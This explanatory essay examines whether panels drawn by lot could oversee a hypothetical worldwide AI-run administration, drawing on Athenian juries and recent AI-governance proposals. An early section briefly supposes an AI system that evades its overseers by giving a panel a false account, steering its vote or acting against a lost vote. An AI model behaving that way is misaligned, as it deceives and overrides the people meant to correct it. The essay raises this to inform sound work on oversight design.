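# Randomly selected citizen panels as overseers of an automated world administration

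## What are panels chosen by lot, and what would they be overseeing?

Sortition is choosing people for a public task by lottery instead of by election or appointment. Most people know it from the trial jury. In the past two decades, governments have also used it to form citizens' assemblies, in which roughly 50 to 200 people hear evidence, deliberate over several sessions and make recommendations. A more speculative proposal would have people drawn by lot oversee a worldwide authority in which AI systems do most of the work, to keep that authority answerable to those it governs.

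Suppose such an authority exists and four countries share a river. Rainfall in the headwaters has declined, so the authority proposes a new division of the water. The country upstream would give up part of its irrigation supply, the two in the middle would keep what they have, and the country at the mouth would get more because seawater has begun to seep into its wells. The systems behind the plan have modelled rainfall, harvests, prices and migration for decades ahead, and nobody could redo the work. Five hundred people from around the world, chosen by lottery, hear the case for the plan and the upstream country's objections. They then vote yes or no on the plan, and a no vote stops it.

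"Panel" is the general word for any body of this kind, and the same 500 people could do different jobs. If they had to draft a rule for sharing all rivers during droughts, they would be a citizens' assembly, though an unusually big one. If a rule already exists (say, that no country's irrigation may come before another's drinking water) and they have to decide whether the plan follows it, they are an oversight jury. An oversight jury judges a particular official decision against a stated standard and does not write policy. A bare yes or no suits a jury better than an assembly, provided that someone has stated the standard beforehand, because without one the 500 can report only whether they like the plan.

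### An authority with nothing above it

The administration in this example is a single worldwide body in which AI systems do most of the work. It is one form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition is deliberately broad, so a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. A singleton need not be uniform internally. For example, its inhabitants or their elected representatives might set its goals.

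On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, including small ones such as a quarrel over a river. The main drawback he sees is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state governs badly, rivals overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A singleton has no outside states to correct it, and Bostrom adds that it might last for ever once formed, if its security technology can keep internal challenges from emerging. Any correction has to come from within, which is the main reason for taking an internal check such as a panel seriously.

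But the same definition creates a difficulty for panels, since an agency able to defeat every threat to its supremacy can also ignore 500 people with a vote. Any argument for panels therefore has to assume that the AI systems at least try to carry out their mandate. If they do not, no panel can help, because a system more capable than its overseers and intent on evading them could give the 500 a false account of the river, steer the vote, or divert the water after losing. The people who build and test the systems would have to settle whether the systems have sound aims before any panel was chosen.

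This is a lot to assume, but a panel would still have plenty to do. A mandate to share water fairly does not determine how many lost harvests upstream are worth one safe well at the coast, and a well-meaning system may make a choice that most people would reject, or simply make a mistake. The people who write its instructions, maintain it and supply its data can also have aims of their own.

### How Athenians judged their officials

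The usual precedent for ordinary people judging those in power is Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BCE. Lane (2024), in *Democracy*, cites Aristotle's list of the marks of a democratic constitution, which includes short terms, appointment by lot to all offices except those that need experience and skill, and judges "selected out of all" who decide the most important matters, including the audit of officials' accounts. The Athenians elected only about one officeholder in twelve, namely their military commanders and, later, the top financial officials. Ordinary citizens seldom addressed the assembly, where a few wealthy and practised speakers did most of the talking. According to Lane, ordinary citizens exercised power by deciding whose advice to follow and by controlling high officials through audits and trials.

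Each year the Athenians drew 6,000 potential jurors by lot, probably from male citizens aged thirty or over who had volunteered (Lanni 2026, *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury*). Athens had perhaps 30,000 citizens at the time, so the pool included roughly one in five. Private disputes went before 201 jurors, or 401 if the sum was large. Public cases, which included charges against officials, usually went before 501, and a few important political trials had as many as 2,501. Lanni cites an estimate by the historian Mogens Hansen that the courts needed between 1,500 and 2,000 jurors a day on 175 to 225 days of the year. *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*, by Bers and Lanni, gives a slightly lower range of 150 to 200 court days.

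In fifth-century Athens, jurors queued and the first to arrive got the seats. In the fourth century, the Athenians replaced the queue with a lottery on the morning of the trial. Each man dropped a ticket with his name on it into a chest. A man chosen by lot hung the tickets in order on a bar, since a permanent ticket-hanger might have learned to tamper with the result. The presiding official then drew black and white dice, with one white die for every five jurors needed. Those selected drew a counter for a particular courtroom and received a staff in that courtroom's colour, so that anyone who entered the wrong one could be spotted. Further draws decided which magistrate presided in each courtroom, who ran the water clock and who counted the votes. Nobody knew who would be on a jury until the draw, so litigants could not bribe its members beforehand. Bers and Lanni think the procedure was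 probably meant in the first place to prevent such bribery.

The two sides spoke for themselves under time limits, and no trial lasted longer than a day. There was no professional judge, and the presiding magistrate did not instruct the jurors in the law or interrupt a speaker who strayed from the point. The jurors voted as soon as the speeches ended, without formal discussion. They had often been shouting at the speakers for hours, though, and Bers and Lanni suggest this may have been a primitive substitute for discussion. Each juror held two small discs, one with a hollow axle for the prosecution and one with a solid axle for the defence. He could hide his choice by covering the ends of the axle with finger and thumb as he dropped the disc into the urn for valid votes. The majority decided, and there was no appeal.

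There was no public prosecutor either. Anyone could bring the charge in a public case, and a prosecutor who failed to win a fifth of the votes owed a fine of 1,000 drachmas, perhaps 500 days' wages for a skilled workman. The fine discouraged frivolous and extortionate suits, but it did not make prosecutors disinterested. In the surviving speeches, they tend to be personal enemies of the accused or to have something to gain from a conviction.

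The decisive check on Athenian officials was the audit at the end of their term. Ten auditors, also chosen by lot, received the accounts of everyone who had held office and brought them before a court. An official convicted of embezzlement or bribery had to repay ten times the sum, while one convicted of lesser misconduct repaid only the sum itself. An examiner for each tribe then sat in public during market hours, and for three days anyone could hand him a written charge, on public or private grounds, with a proposed penalty. If the examiner thought a charge had merit, he passed it on, and in a public matter a jury might make the final decision. The assembly also voted ten times a year on whether serving officials were doing their duty. In 330 BCE the orator Aeschines told a jury that nothing in the city was exempt from audit, investigation and examination. His speech is quoted at the start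 of *Dangerous Counsel*, a study of accountability in ancient Greece.

Only jurors, the group he was addressing, were exempt. They faced no audit, and nobody could prosecute them for a verdict. Lanni thinks the crowd at the trial partly made up for this, because a juror might have to explain himself to bystanders, neighbours and the women of his own family.

Historians disagree about how the Athenian courts related to the rest of the constitution. Hansen argues in *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens* (2010) that the people's court was separate from the assembly and that fourth-century Athenians ranked it higher. The older view is that the jurors were the people, sitting in judgment. Hansen quotes a colleague's remark that nearly every later scholar had rejected his conclusions, though hardly any agreed on why. Applied to panels, the older view implies that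 a panel that vetoes the water plan speaks as the public and its authority needs no further explanation, while on Hansen's view the panel is a distinct organ of government whose authority has to be explained.

It is much harder to establish how well Athenian juries judged than how they worked. About a hundred court speeches survive, almost never from both sides of a case and usually without the result. Juries gave no reasons, so we can't tell how often the verdicts were right. The best-known verdict, the conviction of Socrates in 399 BCE, has damaged the courts' reputation ever since, but one trial is weak evidence about thousands of others. Athens does show that a city can have large juries of ordinary citizens decide cases day after day for generations.

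### The slaves who kept the records

Ismard (2017) argues in *Democracy's Slaves* that the amateurs who governed Athens depended on skilled experts whom the city owned. These public slaves, the *dēmosioi*, worked as court clerks, archivists, accountants and policemen, and many, according to Ismard, had knowledge and skills beyond those of the average citizen. A magistrate chosen by lot might hold his post for a year and never again, while the slave who looked after the records stayed. For instance, a public slave kept the tablets that showed what contractors and leaseholders owed the treasury, and brought them out on the day of payment.

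*Paulin Ismard* (2016), a review in sehepunkte, calls Ismard's thesis bold. Its political claim is that Greek citizens could hold to an ideal of direct and transparent rule by the community because slaves supplied the expertise out of sight. The citizens bought foreigners to do administrative work instead of handing power to an administrative class from among themselves.

If Ismard is right, Athens is a closer but less comfortable precedent for the administration than it first appears. It suggests that people can keep political control over experts who know more than they do. But the arrangement relied on slavery and on a strict separation of expertise from decision-making, with magistrates answering for the accounts that slaves kept. In the administration, the same systems would supply the expertise and make the decisions. The review in La Vie des idées (2015) also describes the public slaves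 as an extremely mixed group that never formed a corps, so they could hardly have acted as a body against the citizens. The administration's systems, by contrast, might well be copies of a few designs, with the same tendencies and blind spots.

### What carries over from Athens

A panel of 501 people is harder to bribe or frighten than a bench of three judges, and a government with a stake in the river could not know in advance whom to approach. This protection would be weaker than it was in Athens, where a jury formed in the morning and dissolved by evening. A panel would need weeks to understand the water plan, which would give outsiders more time to find its members.

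Members of the river panel would also serve briefly and have no career to protect, as Athenian jurors did. An Athenian juror had no office to lose by offending a general. He won no crown for his work, and speakers who listed their services to the city did not include jury duty. A panel member would have no re-election to fight and no superior to please. The drawback is that nobody would hold the panel to account for a careless vote. Bystanders may have restrained an Athenian juror, but the panel would lack that check because most of its 500 members would go home to people who had never heard of the river.

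It is less clear that modern panelists would share the jurors' motives. Jurors' pay stayed at three obols a day while an ordinary day's wage rose to between nine and fifteen, yet enough people still served. Lanni's explanation is that jurors enjoyed judging rich and powerful men and deciding what counted as decent conduct. Panelists might find some of that satisfaction in a case about fair shares of water, but it would be harder to find in one about the assumptions of a rainfall model.

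The rough equality between Athenian jurors and the officials they judged clearly does not carry over. Most officials were chosen by lot, as the jurors were, and because a man could hold most civilian offices only once, many men did the work. A jury could therefore include men who had done a job similar to the defendant's. Elected generals knew more about war than a potter on the jury, but the potter could tell that a fleet had not come back. The capability gap between the administration and a panel, meaning the difference between what the administration can work out and what its overseers can check, would be larger than any an Athenian court faced.

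The penalties do not transfer either. The Athenians fined Pericles and removed him from command, and they exiled the historian Thucydides after a military failure. An AI system has no property to forfeit and no home to be exiled from. A panel can block the water plan, but fear of the audit presumably kept some Athenian officials honest before anyone accused them, and that deterrent has no obvious equivalent for an AI system. Deterrence matters less if the systems are trying to do their job. In that case, the river panel would look mainly for honest errors and misplaced priorities, whereas the Athenian auditors spent much of their effort looking for thieves.

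### Why choose by lot?

The oldest reason for choosing people by lot is equality. In the Athenian view, as Lane describes it, holding an election implies that some people are better than others for some purposes, while a lottery does not. Aristotle's democrats thought it best to have no ruler at all, and next best to take turns ruling and being ruled. The Greeks were not alone in using lots. Lane cites work by Tejas Parasher on three Indian historians of the 1920s who saw ancient territorial assemblies as a model for modern India. Some of these assemblies drew their committees by lot and made every member account for his conduct.

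Only part of this reason holds on a world scale. Everyone can still have an equal chance of being picked, but hardly anyone will get a turn. If a new panel of 500 sat every day for sixty years, about eleven million people would serve, or roughly one adult in 500. An Athenian citizen who wanted to judge could expect to do so, whereas nearly everyone under a world administration would be governed for life without ever sitting on a panel. The ancient ideal of taking turns therefore cannot justify the arrangement.

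Another reason to choose panels by lot is to resist capture, meaning control of an institution by the interests it should restrain. A faction cannot campaign for a randomly drawn seat, and a patron cannot promise one. Some theorists call the draw a "blind break" because it excludes all reasons for picking one person over another, both good and bad. The political theorist Samuel Bagg bases his argument for oversight by lot on the use of lotteries to prevent corruption. However, a lottery protects only the selection of members, and even the draw needs guarding. When the Athenians let local districts fill certain offices, the districts began selling the places, so the city moved most of those draws to the larger tribes.

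The reason modern advocates stress most is that a large enough random sample will resemble the population it comes from in age, sex, income and opinion, subject to sampling error, in a way that elected chambers rarely do. Athens offers some support. Taylor (2007), in *From the Whole Citizen Body?*, found that the lot spread offices widely across Attica, the territory of Athens, while elections favoured districts near the city. The Athenian juries are weaker evidence of this resemblance, because their members volunteered and comedies of the time portray them as old and poor. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not serve at all.

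Making a panel resistant to capture can conflict with making it resemble the population, and supporters of sortition disagree about which is the purpose of choosing by lot. In the online discussion of *The Blind Break, the Invisible Hand and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014), one commenter dismisses the blind-break argument as incoherent and holds that sortition is about statistical representation. Another replies that an equal chance for all is exactly what shields the selection from faction and corruption. In practice, organisers who want a representative panel will adjust the sample when too few young people or too few farmers accept the invitation, and each adjustment reintroduces the human judgment that, on the other view, the lottery is meant to exclude.

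The answer for the river panel probably depends on its task. If the 500 members have to say what a fair division of water would be, they need to resemble the people who will live with it. If they only have to decide whether the administration followed a rule that others wrote, it matters more that none of the four governments could have chosen them.

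## Who has proposed such panels, and with what powers?

Nobody appears to have published a design that places a panel drawn by lot over a worldwide administration run by AI systems, though a few writers have come near it. The unsigned essay *Rapid fire governance* proposes helping a human legislature check a superintelligent executive by giving the United States Congress AI systems as strong as the executive's and the power to suspend payment for the executive's computing. Citizens' assemblies would mainly help people work out their values. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign for a new intergovernmental organisation, proposes an authority more like a worldwide administration. According to *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, the organisation's member states would jointly build the most capable safe AI and ban unsafe systems. But under the plan in *Harnessing AI*, a random draw would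 fill only 5 per cent of the seats in the organisation's assembly, while citizens would directly elect another 20 per cent.

Anyone designing the river panel would therefore have to borrow from proposals made for other purposes. The most useful is twenty years old and does not mention AI.

### Drawn voters in international organisations

In *Making International Organizations More Democratic*, the economists Stutzer and Frey (2005) argued that taxpayers have little control over the officials who run the international bodies they fund, such as the World Bank and the United Nations, while governments, businesses and campaign groups have considerable influence. They wanted to give the citizens of every member state a direct vote. Since a referendum among a billion people is barely manageable, a random draw that gives each citizen the same chance would pick a smaller number to vote on everyone's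 behalf. Frey and Stutzer (2006), in *Strengthening the citizens' role in international organizations*, call the people drawn "trustees".

Trustees could start an initiative, a proposal to change the organisation's ground rules. Once enough of them had signed it, the managers would have to put it to a binding vote of all the trustees. The managers would also have to hold a referendum before making any fundamental change to the ground rules or extending an international agreement. In some cases this vote would replace ratification by national parliaments. Trustees could also vote to remove those in charge of an institution before their term ends, a power known as recall, although Stutzer and Frey give this a lower priority. Trustees would not elect anybody. Top officials would get their posts as they do now, which Stutzer and Frey hope would keep public debate on issues rather than on whether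 a candidate comes from the "right" nation.

The trustees resemble a small electorate more than a citizens' assembly. Stutzer and Frey expect them to learn what they need from experts, campaign groups, the mass media and arguments with fellow citizens, and describe no facilitated sessions or shared programme of evidence.

The trustees also could not stop the water plan directly. If the administration had drawn it up under existing rules, no referendum would be required. They could launch an initiative to add a rule about shared rivers to the administration's constitution, or recall whoever was in charge. Both are slow, blunt ways to settle a dispute over one river, though a new rule would also apply to all later disputes over shared rivers.

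Stutzer and Frey leave most of the details open but explain the trade-offs of each choice. They start by giving every citizen equal weight, which is closest to the usual understanding of democracy and gives populous countries the most trustees. India and China would supply about a third of them in a worldwide draw. An organisation could instead allot trustees by financial contribution, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund allot votes, or draw the same number from each country to protect small members from exploitation. A double majority, which requires most voters and most countries to approve a proposal, would also protect small members. Stutzer and Frey also consider requiring more than a simple majority, because the existing rules at least reflect some past consensus.

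They do not specify how long trustees should serve. Short terms let more people serve and bring in a wider range of preferences, while long terms give trustees time to learn what the organisation does. They suggest longer terms for decisions that depend more on experience and factual knowledge.

Stutzer and Frey discuss whether to keep trustees' names secret. Secrecy would protect trustees from pressure groups, while publication would let other citizens bring their concerns to them. Stutzer and Frey favour publication because national authorities would run the draw and so would know the names anyway. Secrecy would therefore hide the trustees from everyone except governments, which are often the most able to pressure them. Under their proposal, the law would punish both offering and taking bribes. If the automated administration ran its own draw, it would be in the same position as those governments,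 except that it would know the names of all trustees worldwide.

If a recall requires too few signatures, managers will worry about keeping their jobs and take a short-term view, but if it requires too many, they will be hard to remove. Stutzer and Frey think the number can be high where an organisation's tasks are so precisely defined that managers have little discretion. By that reasoning, it should be low for an administration whose mandate covers most of public life.

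Their main example is the United Nations. The five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto any important decision, including changes to who sits on the Council. Under the scheme, trustees could collect signatures for an amendment to the UN Charter that created, say, a rotating Council that decided by qualified majority and was accountable to the other member states. The UN would then have to put the amendment to a vote of all the trustees, and it would become binding if a majority of voters and a majority of countries approved.

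The UN Charter contains no such procedure, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block the amendment needed to add one. Panels overseeing a singleton would be even harder to introduce, since an authority that is already supreme has little reason to accept a new check. The panels' rights would probably have to be in its founding rules.

Stutzer and Frey also address the objection that officials would know more than the trustees. They reply that officials know more than elected politicians too, and that people inform themselves better when they have more to decide. They cite econometric studies in which more extensive rights to vote on issues were associated with lower public debt and a better-run public sector. Much of this evidence comes from Switzerland, where whole electorates vote on matters close to home, so it only weakly supports letting a random sample of strangers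 vote on the charter of a world body.

They concede that an undemocratic government could tamper with the list of voters or tell its trustees how to vote. They say this would be no worse than the present arrangement, in which such governments already choose their own delegates. That seems fair for an ordinary international organisation, but it is less reassuring for the administration, where a bloc of trustees under instruction could help rewrite the constitution of the only authority there is.

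### Why its inventors opposed a world government

Stutzer and Frey offered their scheme as an alternative to a world government, which they considered both undesirable and unlikely. They argued that it would have to be a huge bureaucracy, probably more wasteful than existing international bodies. People who felt oppressed or overtaxed would have no other country to move to. Its leaders would hold unprecedented power, and they saw no reason to think absolute power would corrupt these leaders less than it has others. They also thought nation states, least of all the United States, would not give up even small parts of their power to such a government.

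The point about waste might be weaker if AI systems did most of the work, but the point about having nowhere else to go, which Bostrom also makes, would be just as strong.

Stutzer and Frey's scheme also depends on governments having to deal with one another. They admit that international agreements have almost no direct means of enforcement and rely on legitimacy instead. Once a majority of trustees has approved an agreement, a government can't easily claim that its people find it too burdensome. A world administration might simply put up with the embarrassment of making such a claim, because it would have no other governments to deal with.

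### Measuring how much power changes hands

The trustees would have much more power than most of the panels that people have since proposed for AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare them. Its Democracy Levels framework ranks arrangements by how much decision-making power has passed from a "unilateral authority", which can act without anyone's approval, to a democratic process. The framework draws partly on the levels used for self-driving cars, which track how far control has moved from the driver to the machine.

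- **Level 0:** the authority decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a democratic process informs the decision. The authority holds one when it likes, chooses the question and interprets the answer.
- **Level 2:** the process produces a decision that is ready to carry out. It takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand.
- **Level 3:** the decision is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the remit.
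- **Level 4:** the authority has committed itself in advance to holding a binding process whenever a stated condition is met.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place, under a system of checks and balances.

The panel would be at level 1 if the administration chose to ask the 500 for their views on the water plan. It would be at level 4 if every plan that cut a country's water supply by more than a tenth had to go to a panel for a binding vote.

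The same organisation can be at different levels for different kinds of decision. Stutzer and Frey's trustees would be at level 4 on the organisation's constitution, because any major change triggers a binding vote. They might reach level 5, since an initiative could change the rules for initiatives. They would be at level 0 on day-to-day business. Recall fits the scale badly, because Ovadya and colleagues had decisions about rules and policies in mind, and a recall vote removes the people who make those decisions.

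Ovadya and colleagues warn that if participants are badly informed, unrepresentative or open to manipulation, moving up the scale may only bind the authority to a bad decision. The authority must also be able to bind itself, technically as well as legally. They think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision harms or benefits third parties, when the people affected cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. Nobody could opt out of a world administration, so on this view it would have stronger reason to share power than any company or state.

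### Consulting the world about AI

Most proposals for AI panels start near the bottom of the scale. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the psychologist Gary Marcus told the US Congress that AI needed its own regulatory agency, and neither mentioned the public. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) responded by proposing a global assembly alongside local ones, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was then Taiwan's digital minister. The global assembly would agree on limits for AI and write a universal bill of rights, while the local assemblies would write policies for their own legal systems. The United Nations would commission the process, and experts in AI and participatory democracy would help design it. Former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern it, with a balance between the global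 North and South.

The bill of rights is meant to "inform" the development of AI, which amounts to level 1. Landemore and colleagues do not say how many members would serve or for how long. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, also argue for a global assembly. They report that organisers are already setting one up, although its first subject is climate.

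By August 2026, Landemore had come to doubt that there was time to do things in that order. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes starting with a mass online consultation run through the big AI platforms, because no government or broadcaster can reach so many people so quickly. OpenAI alone reported more than a billion monthly users of ChatGPT in June. The chatbots would ask people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI, broken down by region where opinions differ. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow, along with referendums where possible, and a final global citizens' assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

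Only the last stage clearly relies on sortition. The people who answer a chatbot's questions are self-selected users, and Landemore accepts that they may be unrepresentative. She points out that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and that later generations built on those texts and corrected the exclusion. The long time women waited for that correction makes the comparison less reassuring.

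Landemore also acknowledges a problem with the models that would write the draft, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society. Using several models might leave a record of how they differ, but a few companies would still control all of them.

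The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. States that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable terms for computer chips. The proposal is still level 1, despite this outside pressure.

### Panels that would make binding rules

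The most detailed design is in AIRA, an unsigned constitution for an "Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority". Yale students probably wrote it in the spring of 2023, since its references include a lecture that Landemore gave there that February.

Its General Assembly would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries. Organisers would use a NASA database of population density to draw six places at random in each country, and a team would visit each place to recruit one person. The members would meet in person for two weeks, working seven hours a day, and would be paid on the UN's scale. They would spend roughly the first week learning and the second deliberating. New regulations would need a two-thirds vote, and experts could join the discussions but not vote. The members could replace a biased facilitator by a simple majority.

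Every country would have the same number of members, so Tuvalu would have as many as India. This is meant to keep China, India and the United States from dominating, and it is the opposite of Stutzer and Frey's starting point.

A Governance Committee of 25, confirmed by two-thirds of the assembly, would decide whether companies had complied and impose any penalties. Independent arbitrators would settle disputes. The proposal uses arbitration because courts in 172 countries recognise arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958, so the authority would not need a law in every country.

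However, arbitration binds only those who agree to it. The authors assume that AI companies will submit to the authority to win customers' trust and avoid blame for hard ethical choices. The document is also inconsistent about the authority's powers. In the chapter on jurisdiction, the authority "will recommend regulation" on many subjects, but in the chapter on structure it passes laws and punishes those who break them. If it can pass and enforce laws, the assembly is at level 3 for companies that have signed up. The assembly would meet only at irregular intervals, and each group of members would serve for two weeks, so nobody would oversee the committee between sittings.

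*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by One Project, an organisation that campaigns for a more democratic economy, is more ambitious and less precise. It proposes a Global AI Assembly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies and other democratic processes would set its goals and "red lines", and decide which risks are unacceptable and how the world should share the wealth from AI. An expert body would then turn these goals into technical standards. Existing governments would do most of the enforcement, through regulation, taxes, controls on advanced chips and public shares in AI companies. One Project thinks the scheme could work without autocratic states such as China, provided the democracies that control the chip supply cooperate.

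The assemblies' goals would be binding, as at level 3, but Ovadya and colleagues also require anything above level 1 to be ready to carry out, and a goal such as "share water fairly" is not. In One Project's plan, the experts would decide what that goal means for the four countries on the river. They would answer to the assemblies, but One Project does not explain how the assemblies could tell whether a standard was faithful to the goal. Checking a standard would be even harder if the experts were AI systems.

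One Project also cites a poll by Blue Rose Research in which 66 per cent of Americans supported citizen panels helping to set AI rules. The poll is weak evidence that people want panels whose decisions are binding, because a panel at level 1 could also be said to help set rules.

### Choosing from a list

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would give a panel the smaller task of choosing model constitutions, the documents in which AI developers set out the values and rules their models should follow. A council of 100 Americans drawn by lot would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. It would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. Only models trained on one of the three would qualify for federal contracts.

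The council would choose a constitution from the submissions, not draft one itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would probably have a central role in preparing the briefing. It would also analyse the submissions and test how models trained on each constitution behaved. If AI advanced so far that the chosen constitution became inadequate, the Center could call the council back and suggest amendments. Each new council could keep, amend or replace the constitution chosen by the last one.

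Companies could ignore the council and give up federal business, though Frazier expects few to do so. The council would be at about level 4 for government purchasing, because it would make a binding choice every two years, but it would have no authority over a company that sold only to private customers. A world administration could do the same by using only systems with an approved constitution. Developers would find it much harder to opt out because the administration would be the sole buyer, but it would also be enforcing the condition on itself.

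### Dividing the work among several panels

Most of the proposals so far rely on one central panel, which would struggle to keep up with an administration that handled water, trade and medicine at once. Vergne (2025), in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, suggests several panels working in parallel. He was responding to essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who fear that powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in everyone else once AI can replace human workers. Vergne would have separate juries for safety, economic transition, rights and justice, and the global commons. A "meta-jury" would resolve conflicts between them, and an open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Members could use open-source AI assistants to translate evidence, look for counter-arguments and run simulations.

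A meta-jury might be needed when two juries disagree. A jury on the global commons might approve the water plan because it saves the wells at the coast, while a jury on economic transition might reject it because of its effect on the farmers upstream. Vergne does not say how many people would sit on each jury, how long they would serve or whether their decisions would be binding, so his scheme has no clear place on the scale.

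Ovadya and colleagues did not rate these proposals, so the levels in this table are estimates based on what each proposal says.

| Proposal | Who is drawn | Number | Term | Subject | Power | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutzer and Frey | Citizens of all member states | Not given | Not given | An international organisation's constitution and managers | Initiative, binding referendum and recall (level 4 or 5 on the constitution) | Nobody inside the organisation, though governments may fail to comply |
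| Landemore and colleagues | People worldwide, plus local assemblies | Not given | Not given | Limits on AI and a bill of rights | Advice (level 1) | Not given |
| Landemore | Nobody at first, then members of local, national and global assemblies | Not given | Not given | A global constitution for AI | Moral and diplomatic pressure (level 1) | The final assembly can replace earlier drafts, and states can ignore the result |
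| Vergne | Citizens, on parallel juries | Not given | Not given | Safety, the economy, rights and the global commons | Not given | The meta-jury, when juries conflict |
| AIRA | Six people from each of 195 countries | 1,170 | Two weeks | Regulation of AI companies | Binding rules for companies that submit (level 3) | Later assemblies, while arbitrators settle disputes |
| One Project | Members of the public, at several levels of government | Not given | Not given | AI's goals, red lines and wealth | Binding goals that experts turn into standards (level 3 on paper) | Not given, though enforcement depends on states |
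| Frazier | US citizens | 100 | Two years | Model constitutions | Sets a condition for federal contracts (about level 4) | Later councils, while companies can forgo the contracts |

None of these proposals clearly gives a panel the job described at the start, approving or rejecting a particular plan. The closest working example in Ovadya and colleagues' paper is Meta's Oversight Board, though Meta did not design it to be representative. They place the board's rulings on individual posts at level 4, but its broader policy advice only at level 1. Among theorists of sortition, Bagg comes closest to the river panel, because he proposes that randomly chosen citizens judge narrow questions instead of designing policy.

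## Should a panel make the rules or check the administration's conduct?

Bagg accepts in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that ordinary people can handle complicated political questions in the right setting. He would still keep panels out of law-making, because the job takes a long time to learn and whoever teaches it gains a great deal of influence.

### Why Bagg would not let panels make laws

Law-making has no fixed subject, since people disagree about what laws should address. Money is limited and policies affect one another, so legislators can't settle one question without taking a view on many others. Anyone writing a law on shared rivers would need to know what farmers can grow with less water, what desalination costs and which other projects would lose funding to pay for desalination. Bagg thinks even the most gifted people would need years of training to form independent opinions on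 everything a legislature considers.

Those years would undo much of the benefit of choosing by lot. Many people could not serve for so long, and those who did would become less like everyone else as they gained expertise and new friends. They might form factions, plan political careers and trade favours. Shorter terms would reduce these problems but leave members more dependent on the facilitators who brief them. Professional regulators often favour an industry because they rely on it for information, and Bagg expects novice members to be at least as susceptible to such influence. Facilitators would become powerful, and anyone with a stake in the laws would try to win them over.

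Some supporters of sortition would limit each panel to one subject so that its members could learn faster. Bagg replies that somebody would then have to divide money and attention among the subjects, which may be the most important decision, and that facilitators would make it out of public view. Other supporters would have a panel approve or reject laws written by an elected chamber. Bagg prefers this because political parties would at least fight over the agenda in public. But members would still have to judge how each law fitted in with the rest, and he expects most of them to side with one party or another.

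Bagg thinks this dependence on facilitators would be a risk even if reformers set up the legislature exactly as planned. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how far staff can steer a panel, and here he relies largely on the comparison with regulators.

Judging one official decision is a much smaller task than making rules. Jurors can take the law as given and ask only whether the decision complied with it, which Bagg thinks they could learn to do in days. Advocates on each side could give them most of their information. These advocates would also try to influence the jurors, but openly, and each would have an opponent to point out what they had left out.

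### How an oversight jury would work

Under Bagg's proposal, an oversight jury would sit for a few days, or a few weeks at most. Service would be compulsory, so that the jury was not made up mainly of people with spare time and strong opinions. The jurors would hear advocates for and against an official decision, then answer a yes-or-no question whose terms lawmakers had fixed beforehand. The challengers would have to prove that officials had favoured a private interest at the public's expense.

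A case could start when an outside group with a right to appeal challenged a decision, or automatically when a decision passed some threshold. Schulson and Bagg (2019) suggested that the US Federal Trade Commission should have to submit to a jury any decision to approve a merger worth more than $1 billion. The jury could approve the merger, reject it or send it back for further review. In Bagg's later paper, some juries could overturn a decision, while others could only refer it to judges, experts or legislators. He expects the prospect of a jury to make some officials more careful.

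The standard of proof would vary with the subject. For a defence contract, challengers might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the winning company had manipulated officials, and lawmakers could define the public interest as getting the service at the lowest cost. For a big merger, challengers might only have to show some harm to the public, such as a dangerous concentration of power, without proving that anyone had behaved corruptly.

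Bagg designed these juries to detect capture, so they would need a broader remit to oversee the administration, because a water plan can be free of corruption and still rest on a mistake or break a rule. Some of the advantages he claims for jurors would also matter less. Unlike career officials, jurors are not hoping for a well-paid job with a company they regulate, but an AI system has no such incentive either. Jurors would still have this advantage over the people who maintain the system and the governments that supply its data. They might also notice something that experts had overlooked because of their shared assumptions.

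Bagg worries most that a jury adds one more body able to block reform. If a jury overturned the water plan, the old division of the river would stay in force and the coastal wells would keep getting saltier. Sending the plan back with reasons would make a better one more likely, though the delay could still do harm.

### Juries that keep watch on one official

Oversight can also be continuous. *Constituency Juries* (2025) proposes giving every elected representative a jury of about 50 constituents, drawn by lot and required to serve for three months. Each month, the jurors would spend most of a week preparing and then question the representative in public. They could issue a formal reprimand or trigger a recall election, in which voters would decide whether the representative kept the seat. Triggering a recall would require a majority at two consecutive sessions. A third of the jurors would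 be replaced after each session, so the second vote would include newcomers.

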